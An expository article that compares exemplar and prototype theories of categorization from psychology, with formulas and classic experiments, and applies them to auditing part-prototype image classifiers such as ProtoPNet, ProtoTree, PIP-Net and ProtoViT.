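# Using exemplar and prototype experiments from psychology to audit case-based neural classifiers

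## Exemplar and prototype theories of categorization

Case-based neural classifiers are image-recognition networks that present the input's similarity to stored cases or learned prototypes as the reason for a decision. Given a photograph of a bird, such a network outputs the label "sparrow" and a small piece of a training photograph. The explanation is roughly "this bird is a sparrow because its head looks like this stored head."

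An auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge whether to rely on that explanation, needs to know whether the network decided that way. The displayed head is not enough to show this, because a network could produce the same label by comparing the photograph with an average sparrow, or by reacting to the green background, without the stored head affecting the outcome.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. Someone who calls an unfamiliar bird a sparrow may be remembering particular sparrows or using a general idea of what sparrows look like, and the answer is the same either way. Exemplar theory holds that people compare the bird with exemplars, which are remembered training items stored individually. Prototype theory holds that people compare it with a prototype, a summary of the category, such as its average, which need not match any item they have seen.

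People may instead apply a rule, a condition on an item's features that alone decides membership, such as "red and striped". Or they may store a separate summary for each cluster of similar items within a category, so that "bird" might have one summary for songbirds and another for waders.

### Where the theories came from

Early theories of categorization were mostly based on rules. Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, describe mid-century laboratories in which people learned artificial categories with strict definitions, while researchers mostly assumed that everyday concepts had definitions too. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a well-known counterexample, the word "game". Card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses resemble one another in many overlapping ways, but there is no single property they all share. Experiments also raised problems for rules. Goldstone, Kersten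 and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, point out that people contradict themselves when an experimenter asks them twice about the same borderline member. People also rate a robin and an eagle as unequally good examples of birds, although a rule for "bird" admits both equally.

Experiments on the prototype alternative began with Michael Posner and Steven Keele in 1968. They taught people to sort dot patterns that were distortions of a few originals, and found that people classified the originals, which they had never seen, more easily than other new patterns. Stephen Reed concluded from the four experiments in *Pattern recognition and categorization* (1972) that people mostly abstracted a prototype for each category and measured how far a new pattern was from each one, giving extra weight to the features that best separated the categories. Eleanor Rosch applied the idea to everyday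 categories. In *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Mervis reported high correlations between how prototypical people consider a member and how many attributes it shares with the rest of its category.

According to *Prototype models of categorization* (2011), the prototype that summarizes a category might hold its most common features, its average values or even its ideal ones. These can differ, as in an example from Goldstone and colleagues where four lizards have tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches. The most common length is 3 inches, but the average is 4. An auditor who tests for a prototype therefore has to specify which kind of summary to test for.

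Ten years after Posner and Keele, Lee Brooks proposed that much behaviour that looks like abstract thought is really memory for specific cases. Hampton (2003), in *Abstraction and context in concept representation*, calls the thesis radical and describes a later study that supports it. In that study, doctors trained in diagnostic rules still leaned towards a diagnosis when a new skin complaint resembled a case they had just seen with that diagnosis.

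The same year as Brooks's proposal, Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, gave the exemplar idea a mathematical form. In their theory, a new item acts as a retrieval cue for similar stored items, and the judgment derives from those stored items alone. They did not assume perfect memory, since someone who attends to colour may retain little about shape. They also allowed that people might well have category-level knowledge, and proposed only that it plays no part in the judgment. Similarly, a network can store a prototype and show it to the user even though the prototype contributes little to the decision.

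In the 1980s, Robert Nosofsky extended Medin and Schaffer's model to items that vary continuously. The result, the generalized context model (GCM), became the standard exemplar model. According to *The generalized context model* (2012), a person represents "bird" by all the sparrows, robins, eagles, ostriches and other birds they remember, and calls a new object a bird if it is similar enough to some of them.

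### The two models as formulas

Both models represent an item as a point in a space whose axes are the dimensions on which items vary. Psychologists often find the coordinates by collecting similarity ratings for pairs of items and working out positions that reproduce the ratings. An auditor can take coordinates directly from a network's latent space, the space of its internal features, but must choose which layer to use.

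Write $x_{im}$ for the position of item $i$ on dimension $m$. The distance between items $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij} = \Big( \sum_m w_m \, |x_{im} - x_{jm}|^r \Big)^{1/r}$$

The weight $w_m$ is the attention that dimension $m$ receives; the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The exponent $r$ sets how differences on separate dimensions combine. With $r = 1$ the formula adds them, which suits dimensions that people can attend to one at a time, such as shape and colour. With $r = 2$ it gives straight-line distance, which Hampton recommends for dimensions that people cannot attend to separately, such as hue and saturation.

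Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance:

$$s_{ij} = \exp(-c \, d_{ij})$$

Identical items have a similarity of 1. The constant $c$, often called sensitivity, sets how steeply similarity drops with distance. When $c$ is very large, only the closest stored item counts, and the GCM becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the nearest case.

The last step converts similarities into a choice between categories A and B. The GCM sums over every stored exemplar $a$ in A and every stored exemplar $b$ in B:

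$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s_{ia}}{\sum_{a \in A} s_{ia} + \sum_{b \in B} s_{ib}}$$

The prototype model has the same shape, with one summary point per category, $p_A$ and $p_B$, in place of the sums:

$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{s_{i p_A}}{s_{i p_A} + s_{i p_B}}$$

In both, $P(A \mid i)$ is the probability that the person or network puts item $i$ in category A. Many versions used in practice add a response-scaling parameter, which controls how decisive the choices are.

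A made-up example shows where the formulas agree and disagree. Suppose items differ only in length and $c = 1$. Category A has training items of length 1, 2, 3 and 10, with an average of 4. Category B has training items of length 7, 8 and 9, with an average of 8. For a new item of length 4, which matches A's average but was not in training, the prototype model gives A a probability of 0.98 and the GCM gives it 0.88. The models disagree on the item of length 10, the outlier in A. It is 6 away from A's average and only 2 away from B's, so the prototype model gives A a probability of 0.02. The GCM gives A 0.64 because the item exactly matches a stored exemplar in A.

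Because similarity falls steeply with distance, one close match can outweigh several middling ones. When $r = 1$, the exponent is a sum over dimensions, so $s_{ij}$ is a product with one factor per dimension. Medin and Schaffer's original model also multiplied factors in this way, so a single factor near zero makes the overall similarity low. Their example is a mannequin, which resembles a human being in many ways but isn't alive.

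They also worked out that, when similarities multiply across dimensions, an item close to one stored member of its category and far from another has a higher summed similarity than an item moderately close to both. Let $s$ be the similarity factor for a mismatch on any one dimension. A new item that differs from one member on one dimension and from the other on three has a summed similarity of $s + s^3$, while an item that differs from each member on two dimensions has $2s^2$. With $s = 0.5$, these sums are 0.625 and 0.5. Both items have four mismatches in total, so a model that counts matching features with equal weight gives them the same score.

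### Between one summary and every example

The exemplar and prototype formulas differ mainly in how many points represent a category. In *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, Zubek and Kuncheva (2018) argue that this is the only technical difference and that decades of debate obscured it. The prototype model uses one point per category, the exemplar model uses one point per training item, and cluster models use a number in between.

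In the made-up case, suppose category A has two clusters, one centred on 2 for the short items and one on 10 for the long item, while B keeps its single average. Summing similarity over the cluster centres gives A a probability of 0.88 for both length 4 and length 10. The second centre is enough to classify the long exception as A without storing the other items individually.

Nosofsky (1991), in *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization*, proved that John Anderson's model, in which people store clusters, reduces to Medin and Schaffer's model when every cluster corresponds to one exemplar. Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024), in *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, describe the range from prototype to exemplar models in statistical terms. Learning a category means estimating how likely it is to produce any given item.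 A prototype model assumes a distribution of fixed form, such as a bell curve, and stores its centre. An exemplar model builds its estimate from individual examples without assuming a fixed form. Mixture models, which add several simple distributions together, fall between the two.

Human memory may move along this range unintentionally. Goldstone and colleagues mention a person who mistakes two similar Chihuahuas for one dog and stores a blend of both, which is already a small cluster. For a network, it is therefore more useful to ask how many points represent each class, where they lie, and whether they coincide with training items than to ask only whether it uses exemplars or prototypes.

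Rules fall outside the range from prototype to exemplar models, but a rule can produce the same classifications as a model in that range. For example, someone who assigns each item to the category with the nearer average will sort every item the same way as someone who has memorized only the boundary halfway between the two averages. This complicates audits because ordinary neural classifiers learn boundaries without storing any cases.

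### What "prototype" means in the two fields

Machine-learning researchers use the word "prototype" much more loosely than psychologists do. Zubek and Kuncheva compare the two fields' vocabularies and find that "prototype" and "exemplar" both translate into the same machine-learning terms, "example" or "instance". In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the reference points are called prototypes whether they are selected from the training data or generated as new points, which may be physically impossible objects. Zhang and colleagues use the word for trainable artificial inputs. One of their models had 500 of these for 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and they looked like blurry digits. Each category therefore had many clusters, and none of the prototypes came from a single training image.

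The word "prototype" has another meaning in ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares regions of a picture with learned vectors called prototypes. Early in training, these vectors need not correspond to any real image. A later step, projection, replaces each vector with the nearest latent patch of a training image. After projection, each prototype is a fragment of one training image rather than an average. In psychologists' terms it is closer to an exemplar, but it covers only part of an item, and the network keeps a limited selection of these parts rather than every training case.

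Confusing the two meanings of "prototype" could mislead an auditor. In psychology, a prototype is a summary of a category, such as its average. A part-prototype network is supposed to classify images by comparing them with particular stored fragments. If the network responds most strongly to images near the average of their class, an auditor using the psychological definition might conclude that it works as advertised, but this response doesn't confirm that it makes those comparisons. Calling the summary an "abstract prototype" and the numbers inside the network a "prototype vector" avoids the confusion.

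### Transfer, typicality and model fit

The most direct evidence psychologists had was transfer. They trained people on some items and then tested them on new ones, ideally ones for which the theories predict different responses. The easy classification of never-seen prototypes looked at first like proof of abstraction. Exemplar models predict it too, though, since the prototype resembles all the training items that the experimenter made from it. (The item of length 4 did well under both formulas for a similar reason.)

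In their abstract, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, Posner and Keele leave open whether people abstract the prototype during learning or only when they first see it in the test. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) argue in *How do we generalize?* that people may generalize by activating several separate memories during the test, so successful generalization does not prove that they had already formed a general representation.

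Typicality was the second line of evidence. People judge robins to be better examples of birds than penguins are, and prototype theory explains this by their distance from the prototype. But a typical bird is also similar to many remembered birds. Nosofsky explored this explanation in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), which used summed similarity to stored exemplars to interpret typicality judgments. Frequency complicates the evidence further. Hampton notes that people may process typical members faster partly because they meet them more often, and that frequency was the main predictor of speed in an easy word-sorting task.

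Researchers tried to decide between the theories by adjusting each model's parameters until it reproduced people's responses as closely as possible, then comparing the fits. Exemplar models repeatedly fit better. Zubek and Kuncheva observe, however, that those studies scored the models on the same responses used to adjust them and did not calculate how well they would predict others, which favours more flexible models. Many of the studies also used the same small artificial design, the 5-4 categories. In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) objected that small, poorly differentiated categories, tested only at the end of training, may push people towards exemplar strategies. Hampton reports that evidence for prototypes tends to be stronger when categories have many members and are easy to tell apart.

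All of this evidence is also hard to interpret because, as Goldstone and colleagues insist, a representation yields no predictions until someone specifies the process that uses it. For example, a person who glimpses a shadowy animal and has to say "cat" or "fox" might wait until the evidence for one passes a threshold, or might compare the two and pick the likelier. These two processes could give different answers from the same stored examples of cats and foxes. So when a prediction fails, the representation or the assumed process may be wrong.

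Goldstone and colleagues also report that researchers who build categories from simple rules tend to find evidence for rules, those who build them by distorting a single pattern tend to find evidence for prototypes, and those who include exceptions that people must memorize find particularly strong evidence for exemplars. They see only a little truth in the cynical explanation that theorists find what they look for. They think people have several strategies and switch between them to suit the categories. Under either explanation, the choice of test items partly determines which theory the results support, which should concern anyone using these experiments in an audit.

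## What a case-based neural classifier claims to do

Before choosing test items, an auditor needs to know how a network is meant to reach its decisions. Most part-prototype networks descend from ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). They trained it mainly to tell apart the 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of almost 12,000 photographs.

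### From photograph to label

ProtoPNet begins with convolutional layers, a standard way to extract features from images. These turn a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds a latent patch, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. The grid keeps the layout of the photograph, so the top-left latent patch describes roughly the top-left of the photograph, although it can also contain information from further away.

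The network also stores 10 prototype vectors for each species, 2,000 in all, and each has the same length as a latent patch. It compares every prototype vector $p$ with every latent patch $z$ by taking the squared distance $d^2 = \|z - p\|^2$, the sum of the squared differences between their entries. It then converts the distance into a similarity score:

$$s = \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

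The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the two match perfectly. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 0.02 scores about 3.93, and a squared distance of 0.3 scores about 1.47. Chen and colleagues illustrate the network with a clay-colored sparrow that scores 3.954 against a stored head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow, close to the last two of these scores.

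For each prototype vector, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so a well-matched wing counts the same wherever it appears in the photograph. The final layer computes a logit for each species by multiplying each of the 2,000 remaining scores by a weight and adding up the results.

Chen and colleagues work through a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head has a similarity of 6.499 to a stored head of that species, and multiplying this by a weight of 1.180 gives 7.669 points. The wing adds 4.950 points and another prototype adds 4.310. The species' total is 32.736, against 16.886 for a rival, the red-cockaded woodpecker. Softmax then converts the species' totals into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The lead of 15.85 points gives the red-bellied woodpecker odds of more than seven million to one over its rival.

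This arithmetic differs from the GCM's, which matters to anyone who wants to fit psychological models to the network's outputs. The GCM adds up the similarities within a category, whereas ProtoPNet adds up logarithms and then exponentiates the total. If every weight within a class is 1 and the rest are 0, the probability of the class is therefore proportional to a product of the ratios $(d^2+1)/(d^2+\epsilon)$, one for each of its prototype vectors. A stored part with no good match contributes a factor close to 1, so it barely changes the product, whereas a badly mismatched dimension in Medin and Schaffer's model can bring the similarity to a stored example close to zero.

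### Training and projection

Training has three stages. In the first, the network adjusts its convolutional layers and prototype vectors together while the final weights stay fixed. Each prototype vector has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. The training objective penalizes wrong labels and adds two further terms. Write $P_{y_i}$ for the prototype vectors of the species shown in training image $i$, and $n$ for the number of images. The cluster cost is

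$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{p \in P_{y_i}} \; \min_{z} \|z - p\|^2$$

where $z$ ranges over the latent patches of image $i$. Making it small ensures that each image has at least one latent patch near at least one prototype vector of its own species. The separation cost is the same expression for the prototype vectors of all the other species, with a minus sign in front. Making that small pushes the image's latent patches away from them.

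For each image, the cluster cost depends only on the closest match between a latent patch and a prototype vector of the image's species. It therefore doesn't penalize a prototype vector that is far from every latent patch, as long as another of the species' prototype vectors is close to one.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype vector with a latent patch from a training image of the same species. The third stage adjusts only the final weights, with a penalty that drives the cross-species weights from −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it is not that one". Training can cycle through the three stages more than once.

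The restrictions have little effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNets built on six sets of convolutional layers with ordinary classifiers built on the same layers. The ProtoPNets identified 76.1% to 80.2% of cropped bird photographs correctly. Two beat their ordinary counterparts, and none fell short by more than 3.5 percentage points. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%. These results show that a network can classify well when it has to base every decision on similarity scores, but they don't show whether a person can understand those scores.

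### What the projection theorem guarantees

Projection changes the network and so could change its predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it does not change a correct prediction under certain conditions. Every class must have the same number of prototype vectors. For each prototype vector, the closest latent patch in the image must be the same before and after projection, and the vector must move only a small fraction of its distance from that patch. The exact limits depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, but even with the most permissive $\delta$, prototype vectors of the wrong classes can move by only about a fifth of that distance.

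When these conditions hold, the correct class's logit falls by at most

$$\Delta = m \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and the logit of any other class rises by at most the same amount. The prediction is therefore safe if the top two logits are at least $2\Delta$ apart. With 10 prototype vectors per class, $2\Delta$ lies between 13.9, when $\delta$ is near 0 or 1, and 16.2, when $\delta$ is 0.5.

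This lead corresponds to odds of at least a million to one between the top two classes. A network that gives one species a probability of 99% and another the remaining 1% has a lead of only 4.6. Projection may leave such a prediction unchanged, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem also assumes that cross-species weights are 0, but they are −0.5 when projection first happens. The mismatch is mild because weights of 1 and −0.5 make the gap between two logits exactly 1.5 times as large as weights of 1 and 0 would. The ranking of the classes stays the same, and the required lead becomes about 21 to 24.

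For ordinary predictions, then, someone has to compare the network's labels before and after projection. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) reports almost no difference in accuracy for a related design, with 82.19% before projection and 82.20% after. The prototype vectors in that design already lay extremely close to real latent patches. According to *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024), projection damaged the performance of another network, ProtoPFormer, probably because its prototype vectors were not close enough to any latent patch, so its developers skipped that step.

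An auditor who receives a finished ProtoPNet can worry less about this, because the network already uses the projected vectors. The theorem addresses whether labels stay the same after the projection step in training, but not whether the explanations given with them are right.

### Designs that change the audit

Later designs and one earlier one differ from ProtoPNet in what they store and how they use it. The earlier one, described in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), compares whole images instead of parts. The network compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 40 numbers and measures its distance from 15 prototype vectors. A second set of layers, the decoder, is trained to turn such lists of numbers back into pictures, so the user can see each prototype.

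Instead of projection, Li and colleagues used two training terms, one that pulls each prototype vector towards at least one training image and another that pulls each training image towards at least one prototype vector. Because these terms only encourage closeness, the decoder's drawing of a prototype may look like a real training digit without being one. An auditor should therefore measure how far each prototype vector lies from the nearest training item. Chen and colleagues also report that the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs.

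Li and colleagues also describe a special case with one prototype vector per class, where an input gets the label of the nearest prototype. This has the same structure as the psychologists' prototype model, although the training term still pulls each prototype towards a real example instead of the category's average.

ProtoTree, the design that Nauta, van Bree and Seifert tested, arranges prototype vectors in a decision tree. At each branching point, the network finds the latent patch closest to one prototype vector and sends the image to the right with probability $\exp(-d)$, where $d$ is the distance between them. This is the GCM's similarity function with a sensitivity of 1. The remaining probability goes to the left, and the final answer averages over all the tree's endpoints. A simplified version follows only the most probable path, which uses about eight prototypes per bird, and gives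 the same label as the full tree 99.9% of the time.

A ProtoTree also uses the absence of a part as evidence. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, the network identifies a scarlet tanager by its red chest, black wing and lack of a black stripe near its eye. The stripe is a stored case that the bird does not resemble, so an audit that only checked whether strong matches affect the output would miss its role.

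*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) goes furthest from the idea of a stored case, because it removes the prototype vectors. Each channel of the convolutional output acts as a detector for one prototype, and the final layer adds up each detector's strongest response using non-negative weights. If no relevant detector responds, every class scores near zero and the network can abstain. Explanations are short, with about four prototypes for the predicted species on the bird photographs.

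PIP-Net has no projection step because it has no explicit prototype vectors to project. The pictures that illustrate one of its prototypes are the training patches to which the prototype's detector responds most strongly. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, call such prototypes indirect, in contrast to ProtoPNet's explicit vectors. An auditor can ask whether a detector affects the decision, but not whether a particular training patch does, because the network does not use any training patch when it classifies.

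Ma and colleagues kept projection in their design, ProtoViT, but replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer. A transformer also divides the image into patches, but its attention mechanism mixes information between all of them. Each prototype consists of up to four smaller vectors, which the network matches to neighbouring patches by the angle between vectors instead of their distance. One version classified 85.4% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 84.3% for the same transformer without prototypes.

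Before making any comparison, ProtoViT subtracts a summary of the whole image from every latent patch. This design lets something at the edge of a photograph alter the description of a bird's foot in the middle, so tests that change one region and measure the score for another are especially important.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are the simplest case. They copy the labels of training items or count them as votes, so those items are exemplars in the full psychological sense. Li and colleagues mention earlier work that applied a soft version of this method in a network's latent space. The auditor's main job is to confirm that the neighbours produce the label, because a developer can just as easily let an ordinary classifier decide and then look up similar training images to show the user.

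In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype models published between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 45 presented methods and only three were analysis papers. They found less theoretical work in recent papers than in early ones such as ProtoPNet's, and no consensus on how to evaluate the explanations. They also report that retraining the same design can yield substantially different prototypes. The results of auditing one trained network may therefore not hold for another network of the same design.

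### The case for built-in explanations

The designers of these networks have a serious argument that their explanations are faithful, meaning they reflect how the network really decides. The argument starts with the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate procedure applied after training. Li and colleagues point out that it may be easy to create several convincing but contradictory explanations of the same decision, none of them correct. The procedure also adds its own assumptions. For example, one technique searches for the picture that most activates part of a network. The raw results tend to be grey and unreadable, so researchers add a preference for natural-looking pictures, which partly shapes the result.

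A case-based network doesn't need a second procedure to explain its decisions. Li and colleagues describe its explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes". In ProtoPNet, the similarity scores in the explanation are the numbers that the final layer adds up, so a reader can reproduce the logits from the full score sheet. Because the final layer receives no other input, the network can't bypass the prototypes when it makes a decision.

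Chen and colleagues apply the same standard to attention models, which highlight the regions of an image that a network relies on. Someone could find the training patches that most strongly activate part of such a model and call them prototypes, but those patches would play no role in the computation, so Chen and colleagues consider explanations based on them not always faithful. They address this with projection, which puts the latent version of a training patch into the computation itself. Ma and colleagues similarly regard prototype vectors without projection, or some equivalent, as arbitrary points with no clear interpretation.

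PIP-Net does not meet this standard, although its developers also present it as faithful by design. The disagreement is about what counts as the explanation. PIP-Net uses its detectors in every decision, but not the patches that illustrate them.

If the designers are right, an auditor can find a network's stored examples by inspecting it, whereas psychologists had to infer people's stored examples from their responses. The argument remains popular. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues still describe the networks' self-explanations as faithful, though they note that the original ProtoPNet is hard to train well and has too many prototypes for people to understand easily.

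The argument is sound when applied to the distance between two lists of 128 numbers, but users instead see two pictures of birds' heads and read that one looks like the other.

### Four claims in "this looks like that"

The short explanation "this looks like that" combines four claims, and a network's architecture supports some of them much better than others:

1. The network stores pieces of its training images.
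2. Its output depends only on the input's similarity to what it has stored.
3. Each prototype in the explanation affects this particular decision.
4. The displayed patch shows what the network matched.

In ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoViT, projection makes the claim about storage true, provided nobody changes the earlier layers afterwards. Fine-tuning those layers changes the training image's latent patches but not the stored prototype vector. An auditor can check for this by running the training image through the finished network and seeing whether one of its latent patches exactly matches the prototype vector. In ProtoPNet, an exact match gives a score of 9.21 when $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. The claim is only approximately true for Li and colleagues' network, and it is false for PIP-Net.

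The architecture also guarantees that ProtoPNet's output depends only on similarities, which the auditor can confirm by reading the code. The final layer's only inputs are the 2,000 similarity scores, and it has no constant term. But the guarantee applies only to the last few steps, and the layers that produce the latent patches are as hard to interpret as those of any other deep network. If those layers encode the green background along with the sparrow's head, the background will affect the similarity score, even though the output still depends only on similarities.

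A short explanation also usually omits some of the similarities that count. The three prototypes in the woodpecker example supply 16.9 of the species' 32.7 points, so about half of the score comes from prototypes that the illustration leaves out. The auditor should also look for negative weights. Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's final weights as restricted to positive numbers, but Chen and colleagues only penalize the cross-species weights during training. Some may remain negative, so that resemblance to one species counts against another.

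The claim that each cited prototype affects the decision is partly guaranteed, because a prototype with a nonzero score and a nonzero weight changes the logit. However, it may not change the label. The woodpecker's matching head contributes 7.669 points, but the species leads its rival by 15.85, so it would still lead without them. If the points for the wing were removed too, it would still lead by 3.2. A prototype might also score about the same on every photograph of a bird, adding points each time without helping to distinguish species. Showing that a prototype makes a difference requires an intervention, such as removing or altering its vector.

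The architecture doesn't guarantee that the displayed patch shows what the network matched. ProtoPNet never uses the displayed patch when it classifies an image. To produce the patch, Chen and colleagues run the training image that the prototype came from through the network, take the 7-by-7 grid of similarity scores for the prototype, and stretch the grid to the size of the image. They then cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. This assumes that each latent patch describes the part of the image at the corresponding position.

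That assumption can fail, because each cell of a deep network's output may draw on the whole image. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem for both transformers and convolutional networks. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) argues that the locations shown in earlier work are misleading. Even a correctly placed rectangle doesn't show which features matched. Two heads may be close in latent space because of their colour, shape or texture, and Nauta and colleagues found that it was not always clear why ProtoTree scored an image as highly similar to a prototype.

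## Transfer tests that separate stored examples from averages

An auditor can tell from a network's code that it stores pieces of training images. The code isn't enough to determine how much the output depends on a photograph's resemblance to one particular training image, because the many layers that turn photographs into latent patches also affect this. Transfer tests measure that dependence from the network's responses. The tester chooses items for which exemplar and prototype theories predict different responses, and writes down the predictions before collecting any responses.

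If testers don't write down their predictions before the test, they could adjust a model's sensitivity or attention weights afterwards until the theory they favour fits. The most useful test items are therefore those for which a theory makes the same prediction whatever those values are.

### The 5-4 categories

The best-known items of this kind come from Medin and Schaffer. They showed people cards with geometric forms that varied in colour, form, size and number. Each property had two values, so four digits describe a card. People learned to sort nine of the 16 possible cards:

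- Category A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- Category B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

Psychologists call these the 5-4 categories, after their sizes. The prototype of A, 1111, combines the most common value of each property. The prototype of B is 0000, although B's members are evenly split between 0 and 1 on the second digit.

The theories disagree about 1110 and 1010. Suppose that every mismatched digit multiplies similarity by 0.3. Card 1110 matches itself, differs from 1010 in one digit, and differs from the other three A cards in two digits each. But it is also only one digit away from two B cards, 1100 and 0110. The exemplar model gives

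$$P(A \mid 1110) = \frac{1 + 0.3 + 3(0.09)}{[1 + 0.3 + 3(0.09)] + [2(0.3) + 0.027 + 0.0081]} = \frac{1.57}{2.205} \approx 0.71$$

Card 1010 has two close neighbours in A, 1110 and 1011, and none in B:

$$P(A \mid 1010) = \frac{1 + 2(0.3) + 2(0.027)}{[1 + 2(0.3) + 2(0.027)] + [3(0.09) + 0.027]} = \frac{1.654}{1.951} \approx 0.85$$

The prototype model reverses the order. Card 1110 is one digit from 1111 and three from 0000, which gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.027), or about 0.92. Card 1010 is two digits from each prototype, which gives 0.50.

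No choice of attention weights can make the prototype model score 1010 above 1110. The two cards differ only in the second digit, where 1110 matches A's prototype and 1010 doesn't, so 1010 can at most tie. Replacing the prototypes with the categories' true averages narrows the gap to 0.74 for 1110 against 0.69 for 1010 but doesn't reverse it. The exemplar model's prediction depends on its settings, though Medin and Schaffer found that it holds over a large range of them.

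As the exemplar model predicts, Medin and Schaffer's 32 participants made more errors while learning 1110 than 1010, averaging 4.9 and 3.3 respectively. In the test afterwards, they also rated 1010 more confidently as an A, but that difference was not statistically significant. The task was hard, and 13 participants never got through all nine cards without a mistake.

*Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules* (Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley, 1992) repeated the experiment with 40 students and tested them on all 16 cards after each of four blocks of training. The table compares the average proportion of A responses with the two models' predictions, again using a factor of 0.3 per mismatch.

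| Card | Status | Exemplar model | Prototype model | Students in Nosofsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | trained as A | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1010 | trained as A | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0111 | trained as A | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 1111 | new | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The students did worse on A's prototype, 1111, than on several cards they had studied, which a prototype model can't explain. Nosofsky and colleagues point out that the opposite result would not have refuted the exemplar model. With a similarity factor of 0.3 per mismatched feature, the exemplar model gives the unseen 1111 a slightly higher probability of being classified as A than the studied card 1010. With a factor of 0.2, the probability is higher for 1010, at 0.92 compared with 0.90 for 1111.

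The students' averages also hide how the gap between the two cards narrowed during the experiment. Students put 1110 in A 53% of the time and 1010 78% of the time in the first test, but 93% and 100% of the time in the last. The theories' predictions move closer together as learners master the training items, and a fully trained network may give both cards the right label with near certainty.

### Objections to the 5-4 evidence

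These categories are small and poorly separated, and with only nine cards to learn, people can memorize them. In experiments, people learned the categories no faster than they learned a separate name for each card. Someone who memorizes the cards may have little use for a summary of each category, so the results may be better evidence about memorizing than about categories like "bird".

Smith and Minda made this objection in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), which reviewed 30 sets of results from the design. They argued that exemplar models fit better only because they reproduce people's advantage on cards already seen, and that other models fit equally well once they can do the same.

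Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms tested 780 models on the same 30 sets in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*. The models covered every possible way of grouping the training cards into clusters and averaging each cluster, with the pure exemplar and pure prototype models at the extremes. The exemplar model had the best average rank, but it was the single best model for only two sets, and the prototype model was never the best. Some mixture of the two did best on most sets. When people answered under time pressure, the prototype model did much better than the exemplar model.

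The design also makes it hard to rule out the use of rules. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) compares human responses to the 5-4 categories with those of Rational Rules, a model that represents categories as logical rules. The rule model accounted for 98% of the variation in human responses, and a neural network first trained on categories generated from such rules accounted for 95%. The responses of a standard network bore little relation to people's. Results from the 5-4 categories are therefore good evidence against a single average per category, but weaker evidence for stored examples.

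Smith and Minda's point about familiar items is the most useful one for an auditor. Training pushes a network towards the right answer on every training image, whatever it stores. High confidence on those images is therefore not evidence of exemplar memory, so the auditor should compare new images with other new images.

### New items that resemble an old case

*Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006) describes a design by Allen and Brooks that tests whether similarity to old items affects how people classify new ones, even when they have a perfect rule. People see drawings of imaginary animals and learn that an animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Otherwise it is a "digger". They practise on eight animals and then classify eight new ones.

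Each new animal is identical to a practice animal except that it has gained or lost its spots. Half of the new animals stay in the same category as the practice animal they resemble, and the other half move to the opposite category, so that the rule and the resemblance suggest different answers. Someone who only applies the rule should do equally well on both kinds, but Allen and Brooks found that people were slower or less accurate on the animals that had changed category.

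Earlier researchers had noticed two other possible reasons for this. First, removing an animal's spots changes its category only if its legs and body indicate different categories. Someone who checks the features in the rule's order must therefore check all three for twins that changed category, but only two for twins that kept it. Second, the easiest animals, whose three features all indicate the same category, were always among the twins that kept their category.

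To control for both, Thibaut and Gelaes ran the experiment again with 24 students, changed the order of the features in the rule, and analysed only animals that required three checks. The effect was no longer significant, with median response times of 1,519 milliseconds for twins in the same category and 1,576 for twins in the opposite one. When they put the easy animals back into the analysis, the difference became significant again, but the practice animals showed a similar difference. The earlier effect could therefore have come from some animals being easier to classify, with or without a remembered twin. Their test still differed from earlier versions because it didn't mix the practice animals in with the new ones.

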